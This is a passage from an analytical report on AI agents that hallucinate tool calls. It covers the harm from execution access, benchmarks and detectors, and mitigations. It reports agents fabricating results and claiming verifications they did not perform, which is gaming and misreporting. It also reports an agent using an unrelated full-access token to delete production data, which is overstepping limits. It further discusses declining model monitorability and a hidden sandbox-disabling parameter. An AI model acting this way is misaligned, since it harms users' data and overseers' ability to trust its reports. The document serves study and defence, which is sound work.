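*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy without deciding whether a model has beliefs in the human sense. A model is accurate if the answer it gives when nothing pushes it in either direction matches the fact, and honest if its statement under pressure matches that neutral answer. Suppose a test has failed. An agent that would say "passed" both when asked neutrally and when pressured in its report to a manager is honest but wrong. If it says "failed" when asked neutrally but reports "passed" to the manager, it is accurate but dishonest.

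On this benchmark, larger models were more accurate than smaller ones but no more honest, and leading models often lied under pressure. Many of them scored well on tests of truthfulness, which the researchers say often measure accuracy rather than honesty. The benchmark does not test reports about tool calls, but its method would work for them too. An evaluator could copy a run just before the final report, ask the copy whether the command succeeded, and compare its answer with the original run's report.

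A model's written reasoning sometimes gives more direct evidence of what it knew. The Verge's *OpenAI’s new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving* describes a test in which researchers asked o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, for a brownie recipe with online references. Its reasoning acknowledged that it could not open web addresses, so ignorance is unlikely to explain why it went ahead without telling the user. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a similar case, in which GPT-5.6 Sol decided to state in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, although it had not done the work to support that claim.

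Tekofsky found nothing like this in AI Village. The project had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each, and nobody had noticed an agent writing that it intended to lie and then doing so. When Sonnet 3.7 invented its player numbers, it wrote in its reasoning only that growth figures would demonstrate relevance, and gave no sign that it recognised the numbers as false.

The absence of such a statement is weak evidence of honesty, however, because a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that overseers could learn less about its behaviour from what they observed. If that trend continues, overseers will be able to settle fewer of these cases by reading a model's written reasoning.

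Investigators can also check whether the model had received the correct information. OpenClaw's agent had received it in the "command not found" message. But a model can fail to use text that it has received. Opus 4.1's memory file held both Heifer's rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim of an endorsement, and the agent never seemed to detect the conflict. In the weather example, by contrast, the model had no observation to contradict when it wrote its final answer.

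Tekofsky reports many self-serving falsehoods, such as Opus 4.1's claim to be winning at Mahjong when it had not matched any pieces. If the errors consistently favoured the agent, that would suggest more than confusion, because random errors should go in both directions. But Tekofsky does not count the errors in each direction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to give up and blame software bugs for its own mistakes. A scoring system that rewards the appearance of success could also bias a model towards self-serving claims even if it never represents them as false. An experiment could help tell these explanations apart by keeping the task and tool results fixed and changing only whether the user can check the report. A confused model should make the same errors in both conditions, so more fabrication when the user cannot check would indicate that the model is responding to the chance of being caught.

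Apologies are as unreliable here as in the July 2026 database case. The model in Claude Code that promised to stop inventing results invented more in its next turn. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early method for training models to admit when they have broken an instruction or taken an unintended shortcut. A correct confession would show that the model can identify the problem when asked, but not that it had identified the problem when it wrote the false report.

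A false statement can begin as an invention and become an honest mistake later in the same run. In AI Village, o3 often filled gaps with placeholders, such as an invented username for an account it had failed to create. At that point, its notes showed that the name was made up. The agents periodically compress their memories to save space, and Tekofsky suspects that this removes the label "placeholder" but keeps the name. The agent would then be repeating what is in its memory when it later gives someone the username. An evaluator who looked only at that last step would miss the invention, which is recorded in the earlier notes.

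## How execution access raises the risk

An agent with execution access can change things outside the conversation, so it can do harm directly, whereas a false report does harm only when someone believes it and acts on it.

### Four factors

The expected harm from a call depends on how often the agent hallucinates, whether the hallucinated call runs, how much it can reach, and whether anyone can undo the result. Let $h$ be the share of an agent's calls that are hallucinated, $r$ the share of those that run, $D$ the average damage from the ones that run, and $k$ the share of that damage that remains after people have repaired what they can. The expected harm per call is

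$$H = h \times r \times D \times k.$$

Suppose an agent hallucinates 1 call in 100, and 1 in 5 of the hallucinated calls is executed. Each hallucinated call that is executed creates 10 hours of work for the company on average, but staff can avoid half of that by undoing the change. The expected harm is $0.01 \times 0.2 \times 10 \times 0.5 = 0.01$ hours of work per call, or 10 hours over 1,000 calls.

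Different people control these factors. The model's developer has the most influence on $h$. The harness and the service behind each tool determine $r$, because they can reject bad calls. The agent's credentials largely determine $D$, and backups and undo functions determine $k$. A company that cannot improve the model can still change $r$, $D$ and $k$.

### The same mistake with four kinds of access

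A shop's manager asks an agent to delete the test accounts that developers left in the `customers` table. Nobody has told the agent how to recognise a test account, so it assumes that any account without a phone number is one. The table has 50 test accounts and 3,000 real customers who left the phone number field blank.

If the agent can only write text, it can suggest a `DELETE` statement but not run it. The statement deletes nothing unless the manager runs it, and the manager may decide not to, knowing that many customers leave out their phone numbers.

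With read-only access to the database, the agent counts 3,050 matching rows and reports them all as test accounts. It cannot delete them, so the damage is a wrong number in its report. It can still look through the rows and may notice that many of the accounts have recent orders.

With permission to write to the `customers` table, the agent deletes all 3,050 accounts. Staff can restore them from the previous night's backup but lose any changes customers have made since. If the `orders` table has an `ON DELETE CASCADE` rule, deleting a customer also deletes that customer's orders. PostgreSQL applies the rule even if the agent's account has no permission to delete orders.

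With a shell and administrator credentials, the agent can also delete the customers' uploaded files, their records in other databases, and the backup that staff would have used to restore them.

The following numbers are invented, but they show how the factors combine.

| Access | Chance that the mistake takes effect ($r$) | Damage in hours of work ($D$) | Share that remains ($k$) | Expected harm per mistake (hours) |
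|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.05 | 100 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Read-only queries | 0.9 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Writes to one table | 0.9 | 100 | 0.2 | 18 |
| Shell with administrator credentials | 0.9 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 900 |

The expected harm is 50 times greater with the shell than with writes to one table. The shell's wider reach multiplies the harm by 20, and the loss of ways to undo the damage multiplies it by another 2.5. A model would have to make this mistake 50 times less often with the shell to keep the expected harm the same.

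An agent that can reach everything can usually reach the backups too, which makes its mistakes harder to undo. In the September deletion of 48,000 files, the agent's script also destroyed the Git history that could have restored them. With read-only access, the agent in the earlier example that invented a status code and deleted 1,000 customers would at worst have produced a wrong count.

### A thousand calls

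A busy agent can make thousands of calls, so a small chance of harm per call adds up. If each call independently has a probability $q$ of doing harm, the probability of at least one harmful call in $n$ calls is

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

For illustration, the table uses a 0.1 percent chance of harm per call and a chance ten times smaller.

| Chance of harm per call | 100 calls | 1,000 calls | 10,000 calls |
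|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63.2% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

If a company switches to a model that is one-tenth as likely to make a harmful call, then has it make ten times as many calls, the chance of at least one harmful call returns to 63 percent.

However, an agent's calls are not independent. If each call has a 0.1 percent chance of doing harm, the chance of at least one harmful call in 1,000 could be anywhere from 0.1 percent to 100 percent. It is 0.1 percent if either all the calls do harm or none do, and 100 percent if exactly one call in every 1,000 does harm.

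Real errors tend to cluster, because the calls in a run share the same instructions and the same false assumptions. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls in 50 runs of 20 calls each, and in 0.2 percent of runs a false assumption makes half the calls harmful. The average chance of harm is still 0.1 percent per call, but the chance of at least one harmful call falls to $1 - 0.998^{50}$, or 9.5 percent. Each affected run, however, contains ten harmful calls. The expected number of harmful calls in all 1,000 is one whether or not errors are independent, because expected values add in either case.

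Errors can also cluster across companies. Copies of the same model tend to behave alike, so renaming a popular tool could mislead many agents on the same day. The chance of harm also changes within a run. It is low while an agent lists files and may rise when the agent tries to get around an obstacle. After an obvious disaster, people usually stop the agent, so the later calls never happen. The 63 percent figure therefore illustrates how small risks accumulate, but it cannot be used to predict when a particular agent will fail.

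### How one wrong argument spreads

A wrong call can also do harm through the steps that follow it. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* tested this by having seven models run the same tasks twice with simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. In one run, the harness replaced one argument in the agent's first tool call with a wrong value that the schema allowed. For example, it changed London to Manchester, swapped one patient's number for another's, or moved a date by 180 days. The agent received the result of the altered call and carried on.

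A program then checked each run against the correct calls and tool outputs. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the error rate rose from 52.4 percent with the original argument to 74.5 percent with the altered one. Agents had already failed about half the tasks with the original argument, so the change could cause new failures only in the 516 tasks they had completed correctly. They failed 286 of those (55 percent) when the argument was altered.

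The effect was about twice as large in the 376 pairs where the altered run executed at least one call and no call failed validation. The error rate in these pairs rose 44.7 points, from 26.3 to 71.0 percent. This comparison is less rigorous because it selects pairs by what happened after the change, which may favour certain tasks or models.

Agents seldom recovered from the wrong argument. In 157 of the 286 newly failed tasks, the agent never repeated the call with the right value. In 135 of those tasks, its answer also contained values that the correct tool output did not support. The other failures included 48 incomplete tasks, 39 refusals and 27 fabricated results.

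A wrong argument can do damage only if the agent is good enough at calling tools. The altered argument made almost no difference to Gemini-2.0-Flash, which rarely ran a tool, or to GPT-4o-mini, which wrote many calls that failed validation. The other five models had increases of 24.6 to 36.0 points.

The models are old and the harness did not show them the tools' schemas, so these percentages do not apply directly to current agents. The experiment may understate the problem in one respect. The harness changed the argument after the model had written its call, so an agent could detect the error when a call for London returned a result for Manchester. If the agent had hallucinated the wrong value itself, the result would match its call.

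Grading only final answers could miss most of this effect. When three LLM judges compared each answer in the same pairs with a short task description, the measured increase was only 2.5 points. The judges marked most answers wrong in both runs, and the descriptions did not contain the correct values.

### Finding the step that went wrong

To repair the damage, someone has to find the step where it began. In *AgentHallu*, Liu and colleagues gave 13 models the full record of a run and asked whether the agent had hallucinated and, if so, which step was responsible. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the right step in 41.1 percent of hallucinated runs, compared with 8.7 percent for random guessing.

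Tool-use errors were the hardest to locate. Five commercial models located an average of 11.6 percent of them, the figure given in the paper's summary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, locating 19.4 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro located 14.6 percent. Random guessing would have located 7.2 percent.

In runs from a tool-use benchmark, human annotators agreed on the step responsible for an error 85.4 percent of the time before any discussion, the highest rate of the five subject areas. Unlike the models, they had the correct answer and a worked solution to compare with the run. This suggests that people can trace these errors when they know what the agent should have done.

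GPT-5 found the responsible step in 40.3 percent of runs with up to five steps but in 23.9 percent of runs with eleven or more. Reading the runs one step at a time raised its overall accuracy from 32.7 to 42.7 percent but used more than three times as many tokens.

Liu and colleagues left out runs on which four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all agreed, so the test contains only difficult cases. Its models also date from 2025 or earlier. A newer model would probably do better on ordinary runs. Still, a company whose agent has made hundreds of changes cannot assume that another model will find the first bad one.

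### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, the date given in AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, a coding agent deleted its production database. The founder's account is Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, the company that hosted the database, replied in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Together they give this sequence:

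1. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing. It found that some credentials did not match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage disk on Railway.
2. It looked for an access token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account.
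3. The agent sent one deletion request to Railway's API. The API deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation. Had someone requested the deletion from Railway's dashboard, they would have had 48 hours to undo it.
4. The volume held the live production data. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane wrote that Railway stored the backups in the same volume, so they were lost too, and that the most recent usable copy was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental companies that could not see their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

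That post dates from about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway could not yet say whether it could recover the data. Abdelwahab later reported that PocketOS had all its data back. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and the API request had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. The data loss was temporary, but the rental companies still had to work without their records.

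Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token has full power over an account. Abdelwahab says Railway offers narrower ones but concedes that the choice was not obvious when creating a token. Each has an interest in blaming the other, but both agree that this token could do far more than its purpose required.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. As in the July database case, this explanation is weak evidence of the cause. If it is right, the call was hallucinated, because it rested on a made-up assumption about the volume. But nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, so the deletion would have been bad judgement even if the guess had been correct. The agent also admitted breaking a rule against destructive commands, but the rule it quoted was about Git commands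 and did not literally cover a request to Railway's API.

Whatever the cause, the same request would have done much less harm with narrower access. With a token that could only change domains, it would have failed with a permission error. A 48-hour delay would have let Crane cancel the deletion, and Railway has since added such a delay to its API.

Fortune (2026) describes a similar loss. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when the agent erased the live system, including a database with years of course records. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the software could not correctly distinguish the real parts of the system from those that were safe to delete. The agent may therefore have acted on misleading information that it did not invent. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support team, so in both cases the customer depended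 on a provider to reverse the damage.

### Excessive agency and incident counts

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, has a name for the weakness in the PocketOS case. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as a vulnerability that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output lead to damaging actions, whatever caused the output. Hallucination is one trigger and prompt injection is another. OWASP gives three root causes:

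- *Excessive functionality* means that a tool can do more than the task requires. For example, a tool for reading documents might also be able to delete them.
- *Excessive permissions* means that the tool's account has too much power over other systems, such as a reporting tool that connects to a database with the right to delete rows.
- *Excessive autonomy* means that the agent can take high-impact actions without anyone approving them.

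PocketOS had at least two of OWASP's root causes, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. In the risk formula, extra functions and permissions increase the damage a call can do, and extra autonomy makes a bad call more likely to run. Irreversibility also raises the risk, although OWASP does not list it as a root cause. A deletion that waits 48 hours is much less dangerous than an immediate one, even if the agent has the same permissions.

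Excessive agency rose from sixth place in OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main security risks for LLM applications to third in the August 2026 edition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. For this edition, OWASP (2026) used records of real incidents as well as expert opinion. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for automatic classifiers to assign a category. The incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking, and a vote among practitioners for the rest.

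This collection is broader than a list of examples chosen by one company, but it can't be used to estimate how often agents fail, because nobody records the calls that went well. The category also combines hallucinated actions with actions that an attacker caused. The ranking by number of incidents is hard to interpret too. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. Deletions by coding agents may be overrepresented, since dramatic posts about lost databases attract attention.

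Misinformation, which includes hallucinated output, ranked much higher in the incident data than in the vote. Advait Patel, an engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, attributes this to wrong answers now feeding directly into other tools and code. His explanation is consistent with false statements becoming more harmful once software acts on them, but the counts do not establish the cause.

### Invented permissions

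An agent can also invent access it does not have. *HALLPERM* (Alam, Ahad and colleagues) tested for this by giving models tools whose servers accepted more parameters than their schemas listed. For example, the schema of a code-running tool listed only `code`, but the server would also have accepted `sandbox=false`, which turns off the isolation between the code and the rest of the computer.

The test has two measures. For test case $i$, let $C_i$ be the set of parameters in the model's call and $R_i$ the tool's risky hidden parameters. The *implicit privilege escalation rate* (IPER) is the share of the $N$ cases in which the call contains at least one of them:

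$$\text{IPER} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[C_i \cap R_i \neq \emptyset].$$

The bracket counts as 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. The *semantic risk rate* (SRR) uses the model's accompanying text instead. Let $\phi_i$ be 1 if the text claims a power that corresponds to one of the hidden parameters, and 0 if it does not:

$$\text{SRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi_i.$$

In one case, a user asked to run code outside the sandbox. Llama-3.1-8B called the tool with only the permitted `code` parameter but wrote that the code would run outside the sandbox. The case counts toward SRR but not IPER. On a real server, the code would have run inside the sandbox, and the user would have received a false statement about where it ran.

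Alam and colleagues tested 16 models on 768 cases. IPER was 0.78 percent, or six cases, all from three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. None of the eight commercial models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, used a risky hidden parameter. SRR was 65.95 percent overall. It was 100 percent for the code tool, 84.4 percent for the database tool and zero for a weather tool that had no risky parameters.

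Alam and colleagues conclude that checking parameters gives a false impression of safety. The low IPER leaves out an important danger. A model can delete files with a code-running tool by putting the deletion in the permitted `code` string, without using a hidden parameter.

The high SRR is less alarming than it looks. The test requested forbidden actions, and its standard prompt told models to try their best with the tool even if the tool's schema did not list the necessary capability. A keyword filter and then GPT-4o-mini classified the models' text. The code tool's rate was exactly 100 percent across all models and prompts, which suggests the classifier also flagged some text that merely discussed the request. The tools had no working servers, so the test did not measure actual damage.

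A stricter prompt instructed models to use only the listed parameters and to tell the user if those weren't enough. IPER fell from 0.93 to 0.60 percent, a difference of very few calls, while SRR rose from 64.6 to 67.3 percent. The results are stronger evidence that models misdescribe their capabilities than that they acquire new ones.

### Developers' tests of destructive actions

AI companies also test whether their models destroy users' work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 was better than earlier models at preserving users' changes and avoiding accidental destructive actions. OpenAI trained its agents to undo their own changes after long runs without undoing anyone else's. This is difficult when users and other agents are working in the same folder, because the agent has to know which changes are its own.

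Another test in the same document gave less favourable results. OpenAI took records of its staff's coding sessions, cut them off partway, and had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking continue them with simulated tools. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often. It sometimes treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on what it could change, or acted when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of this was minor. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, both models reached 3 in 0.01 percent of cases, and neither reached 4.

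The first two habits can lead directly to data loss. An agent that mistakes a user's files for its own may delete them while cleaning up. The results of the two tests are consistent, since a model can protect work better in situations it was trained on and still overstep in others.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or losing data. In a separate test with difficult or impossible tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time without the safeguards of the released product, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

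That is a very large improvement, but the test measures whether a model respects the limits of its task. An agent that tries to stay within those limits can still be wrong about where they are, as the PocketOS agent said it had been. A score of 0 percent also does not rule out rare failures. A model with a 1 percent chance of failing each trial still has about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 independent trials in a row. Such a test could easily miss a failure rate that would show up when an agent makes thousands of calls.

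### Better models and wider access

Even if the arithmetic is right, the danger may shrink, because newer models make fewer mistakes and most hallucinated calls probably fail without changing anything.

The first point is well supported. OpenAI's results show large improvements, and none of the commercial models in *HALLPERM* used a risky hidden parameter. If a company switches to a model that makes half as many harmful mistakes and nothing else changes, the expected harm falls by half.

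Shan and colleagues searched coding runs only for hallucinated calls that failed visibly, so their count gives limited support for the second point. It doesn't measure what share of hallucinated calls run without visibly failing.

That share may also rise as agents improve. Weak agents often get a call's name or format wrong, so software rejects it. Better agents make fewer of these errors, so a larger share of their remaining mistaken calls run. In the SQL experiment by Mishra and colleagues, showing a model the schema removed most error messages but made silent wrong results far more common. Similarly, in the paired experiment, letting GPT-4o-mini see the tools' schemas raised its accuracy in unaltered runs from 28.2 to 54.5 percent and removed most of the malformed calls that had kept the altered arguments from affecting it.

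In the formula, $h$ can fall while $r$ rises. Suppose an old model hallucinates 10 percent of its calls and 10 percent of those run, while a new model hallucinates 3 percent and half of those run. The share of all calls that are both hallucinated and run would rise from 1 to 1.5 percent.

Even if nearly all hallucinated calls are harmless, a few damaging ones can account for most of the total harm. If 999 out of 1,000 do nothing and one wastes 10,000 hours of work, the average loss is 10 hours per hallucinated call. Someone who judged the agent by its typical mistake would see no problem until the damaging one occurred.

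Better models also tend to get more work and wider access. In the invented example of the test accounts, replacing write access to one table with an administrator's shell multiplied the expected harm by 50. If a company did this while switching to a model that made a tenth as many mistakes, its expected harm would still be five times as high. Crane stressed that PocketOS was using the best model Anthropic sold at the time. The case shows that choosing a leading model was not enough to make that much access safe, although one case cannot show how often such models fail.

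Wider access can also improve safety. ReversingLabs quotes Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, who argues that an AI system needs enough agency to find and repair its own faults. An agent that can read logs and run tests will catch some errors that a restricted agent misses, but it can repair only what is still recoverable. PocketOS got its data back because Railway had copies that the agent's request had not destroyed.

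## Preventing and catching hallucinated calls

Developers can try to stop a hallucinated call while the model is writing it or just before the harness runs it. If the call runs anyway, permissions and backups can limit the damage, and checks on the final message can keep the user from being misled. An agent with execution access usually needs several of these measures because each addresses only part of the problem. For example, a backup can restore a deleted table but cannot correct a false report to the user.

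### Training a model to ask or decline

If a request lacks a necessary detail, every tool call the agent could make is wrong. Relign, a training method from Xu and colleagues, therefore adds two other actions. With `TalkToUser`, the agent asks the user for the missing information. For example, it could ask a customer for the account number that a refund requires instead of inventing one. With `ChangeTools`, the agent indicates that it needs different tools because the current ones don't suit the task.

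In the first of two training stages, the researchers took 10,000 tasks from ToolBench, an existing collection. They left 4,000 unchanged, replaced the tools in 3,000 with unsuitable ones, and removed a needed detail from the other 3,000. They then trained the model on examples that used the new actions in the right places.

In the second stage, the model attempted the tasks itself. The researchers sampled ten attempts in each round, and GPT-4o sorted the actions into correct calls, uses of the new actions and hallucinated calls. Pairs of these actions served as data for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method that makes the preferred response in each pair more likely. The order of preference was

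$$A_{\text{correct}} > A_{\text{ask or change}} > A_{\text{hallucinated}}.$$

Putting correct calls first discourages the model from asking a question when it already has everything it needs.

The table shows the results on the researchers' own benchmark. The reliable pass rate is the share of tasks completed minus the share in which a hallucinated call affected the result.

| Model | Hallucination rate, before → after (%) | Reliable pass rate, before → after (%) |
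|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA 7B | 56.5 → 18.3 | 62.5 → 69.1 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 50.8 → 14.6 | 65.3 → 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.2 → 17.6 | 65.1 → 73.0 |

Most of the fall in LLaMA 3.1's hallucination rate came from the first stage, which alone reduced it to 23.4 percent. The second stage had more effect on the model's reliable pass rate, raising it from 69.6 to 77.2 percent. StepTool, an earlier method that rewards progress on the task but doesn't add these actions, left the hallucination rate at 52.9 percent.

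The benchmark favours Relign, because the researchers made its unsolvable tasks with the same two changes they used in training. GPT-4o also judged both the training data and the test, so the model may have learned to satisfy that judge. On *Gorilla*'s collections of APIs, which Relign's training didn't include, LLaMA 3.1's hallucination rates fell in all six comparisons, by between 26 percent (from 10.4 to 7.7 percent) and 59 percent (from 7.8 to 3.2 percent).

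### The cost of more caution

*The Reasoning Trap* tested two remedies on the model that, after training with reasoning, hallucinated in 90.2 percent of cases where no tool was available. One was a line in the prompt telling the model not to use any tool it hadn't been given. The other was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. When a tool was missing, the preferred response said so and the rejected one invented a result. When the tool was available, the preferred response used it and the rejected one refused.

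| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | No-tool rate (%) | Distractor-tool rate (%) | Score on SynTool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| After reasoning training | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| With the added instruction | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
| With DPO | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

The instruction made little difference. DPO worked much better but erased almost half of the model's gains on SynTool, the set of solvable tool tasks. The resulting model was still better at those tasks than the original model, but it also hallucinated more than the original.

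Xu and colleagues found that Relign reduced hallucination and also improved results on their benchmark's solvable tasks. *The Reasoning Trap* concludes that reducing hallucination unavoidably makes a model less useful, but one DPO experiment on one model is too little evidence for that. The two studies started from very different models, and the one in *The Reasoning Trap* had just learned to keep calling tools until it had an answer. Developers still have to measure task performance along with hallucination, because a model that refuses everything can get a perfect hallucination score.

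### Fixes that depend on familiar tool names

A fix can look effective because it is tested on the same tool names it was trained on. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* compared five methods on six versions of the tool list: the original, one with the correct tool renamed, one with its description reworded, one with its arguments renamed, one with all three changes, and one with similarly named tools added.

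Three of the methods retrain the model: Relign, *Gorilla*'s training with retrieved documentation, and PALADIN, which uses examples of recovery from tool failures. The other two, LinSteer and PRISMS, adjust the model's internal activity as it runs, without changing its weights. All five were tuned on the original tool list.

| Method, on LLaMA-3.1-8B | Original list (% wrong) | Correct tool renamed (% wrong) | Average of six lists (% wrong) |
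|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7 | 50.4 | 41.4 |
| Relign | 14.6 | 55.2 | 42.4 |
| PALADIN | 15.4 | 54.6 | 42.2 |
| Gorilla | 13.2 | 58.9 | 43.4 |
| LinSteer | 15.1 | 54.2 | 42.1 |
| PRISMS | 15.8 | 53.3 | 41.7 |

The first two columns of figures count wrong choices of tool. The average also includes argument errors for the two lists with renamed arguments.

Every method reduced errors on the original list, but none lowered the average across all six lists, either here or on Qwen-3.5-9B. The methods mostly moved errors from the original list to the unfamiliar ones. Across both models, the error rate fell by 8.0 points on the original list and rose by a mean of 2.7 points on the other five, so the overall average rose by about 0.9 points. The paper reports a 13.5-point increase on the other five lists, which is the sum of the five changes.

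The harm on other tool lists appears to come from stronger habits about tool names. All five methods made the model more likely to name its habitual tool when it had no tool list, and the more a method strengthened this habit, the more it raised the average error rate. An experiment with LinSteer gives better evidence of cause, because removing the part of its adjustment that favoured the habitual tool stopped the harm on other lists and kept most of the benefit on the original one.

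*EscapeGuard*, the researchers' own remedy, leaves the model's weights unchanged and acts only when habit and tool list seem to conflict. A small classifier reads the model's internal state and estimates the probability $P$ of a conflict. If $P$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, EscapeGuard increases the attention the model pays to the tool definitions. Attention scores determine how much each earlier piece of text influences the next one. If $z_{ij}$ is the score from the piece being written, $i$, to a piece $j$ of a tool definition, the new score is

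$$\tilde{z}_{ij} = z_{ij} + \lambda\,\frac{P-\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

The researchers set $\tau = 0.6$ and $\lambda = 1.8$. With $P = 0.8$, the formula adds 0.9, which multiplies the definition's weight relative to other text by $e^{0.9}$, or about 2.5. EscapeGuard increases the weight of tool names and descriptions while the model chooses a tool, then the weight of the chosen tool's schema while the model writes the arguments.

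The average error rate fell from 41.4 to 17.2 percent for LLaMA-3.1-8B and from 38.7 to 15.6 percent for Qwen-3.5-9B. When the correct tool was renamed, LLaMA-3.1-8B's rate was 8.6 percent. The comparison with the five methods is somewhat unfair, because EscapeGuard's classifier had learned from examples with renamed tools and the other methods had not. RoTTuning, a sixth method, is a better comparison because it also trains on altered names. It lowered LLaMA-3.1-8B's average to 35.8 percent but made errors more common with reworded descriptions and with similarly named tools.

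EscapeGuard hardly reduces errors in argument values, which depend less on habit. In tests on six models, the rate of these errors fell by less than one percentage point on average. EscapeGuard also needs access to the model's internals, so a developer who uses a closed model through an API cannot add it. That developer can still give internal tools ordinary names and retest the agent after renaming one.

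### Detecting errors from the model's internal state

For every piece of text a model processes, it computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Healy and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise hallucinated calls from these numbers. It uses the last layer's hidden state at the start of the function name, the average over the arguments and the state at the closing bracket, joined into one list:

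$$\mathbf{z} = \left[\,\mathbf{h}_{\text{name}},\ \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{arguments}},\ \mathbf{h}_{\text{end}}\,\right].$$

The classifier turns $\mathbf{z}$ into a probability that the call is hallucinated. If that probability exceeds a chosen threshold, the harness can block the call, ask the user or have the model try again. The model has already computed the hidden states, so the check adds very little delay.

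Healy and colleagues tested it with calculators for finance, health and similar subjects. The last column shows the accuracy of a detector that accepts every call.

| Model | Hallucinated calls caught (%) | Correct alarms (%) | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy of accepting everything (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53 | 86 | 86 | 76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61 | 71 | 73 | 57 |
| Qwen-7B | 62 | 34 | 74 | 83 |

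For GPT-OSS-20B, the classifier misses almost half of the hallucinated calls despite its 86 percent accuracy. For Qwen-7B, two out of three alarms are false, and accepting every call would be more accurate than using the classifier. For two of the models, the counts match the entire collection of 2,411 calls, so the results may include calls from the classifier's training data and could be too favourable.

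The researchers did better on most measures with a simpler method, which was to run each request three times and flag calls that differed. Accuracy was about 94 percent for all three models, with almost no false alarms. It caught 79 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's hallucinated calls and 73 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's, but only 45 percent of Qwen-7B's.

Repeated runs take more compute, and they work only if the model's errors vary between runs. A model may write the same wrong tool name each time. The classifier can in principle catch such errors, but at these error rates it is better suited to flagging calls for a closer check than to approving deletions on its own.

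### Checking a command's assumptions

A harness can also check the environment directly. StateMirror, the detector built by Shan and colleagues, turns a coding agent's command into conditions that software can test. Suppose the agent wants to run a Python script that contains this line:

```python
from dvc import DVC
```

1. StateMirror puts the command into a standard form that includes the current folder. Because the command runs a script, it also reads the script's code.
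2. It extracts the conditions the command depends on. The script has to exist, Python has to be able to import the package `dvc`, and that package has to define the name `DVC`.
3. It checks the files and installed packages without running the command. If it can't determine whether a condition holds, it lets the command through.
4. It finds that `dvc` exists but doesn't define `DVC`, blocks the command and tells the agent which condition failed.

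StateMirror blocks a command over a missing item only if that item has to exist before the command runs. Blocking every command with an unmet condition would stop useful work, since agents often name files they are about to create.

Shan and colleagues tested it on 2,508 calls from failed runs by four coding agents, with these results:

| | StateMirror raised an alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated call | 1,011 | 390 |
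| Other call | 64 | 1,043 |

StateMirror's precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was $1011/1075 = 0.940$. Its recall, the share of hallucinated calls it caught, was $1011/1401 = 0.722$. Its $F_1$ score was 0.817. The best of three language models that judged the same calls scored 0.604 and typically took almost 18 seconds per call, compared with 1.5 milliseconds for StateMirror.

Most of the missed calls involved a condition that StateMirror had failed to extract, for example because it depended on an unusual command option. Recall was only 0.532 on hallucinated calls from successful runs, where more of the errors depended on objects or temporary files that exist only while a program runs.

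More than half of the calls in this test were hallucinated, whereas most calls in ordinary use are sound, so live runs are a better measure of false alarms. In 385 live tasks, StateMirror checked 3,829 calls and flagged 50, of which 46 failed when they ran.

In another experiment, the researchers replayed 79 runs up to the point where StateMirror raised an alarm, then blocked the call and let the agent continue.

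| Average per run | Alarm only logged | Call blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 739 seconds | 623 seconds |
| Steps | 56.0 | 52.7 |
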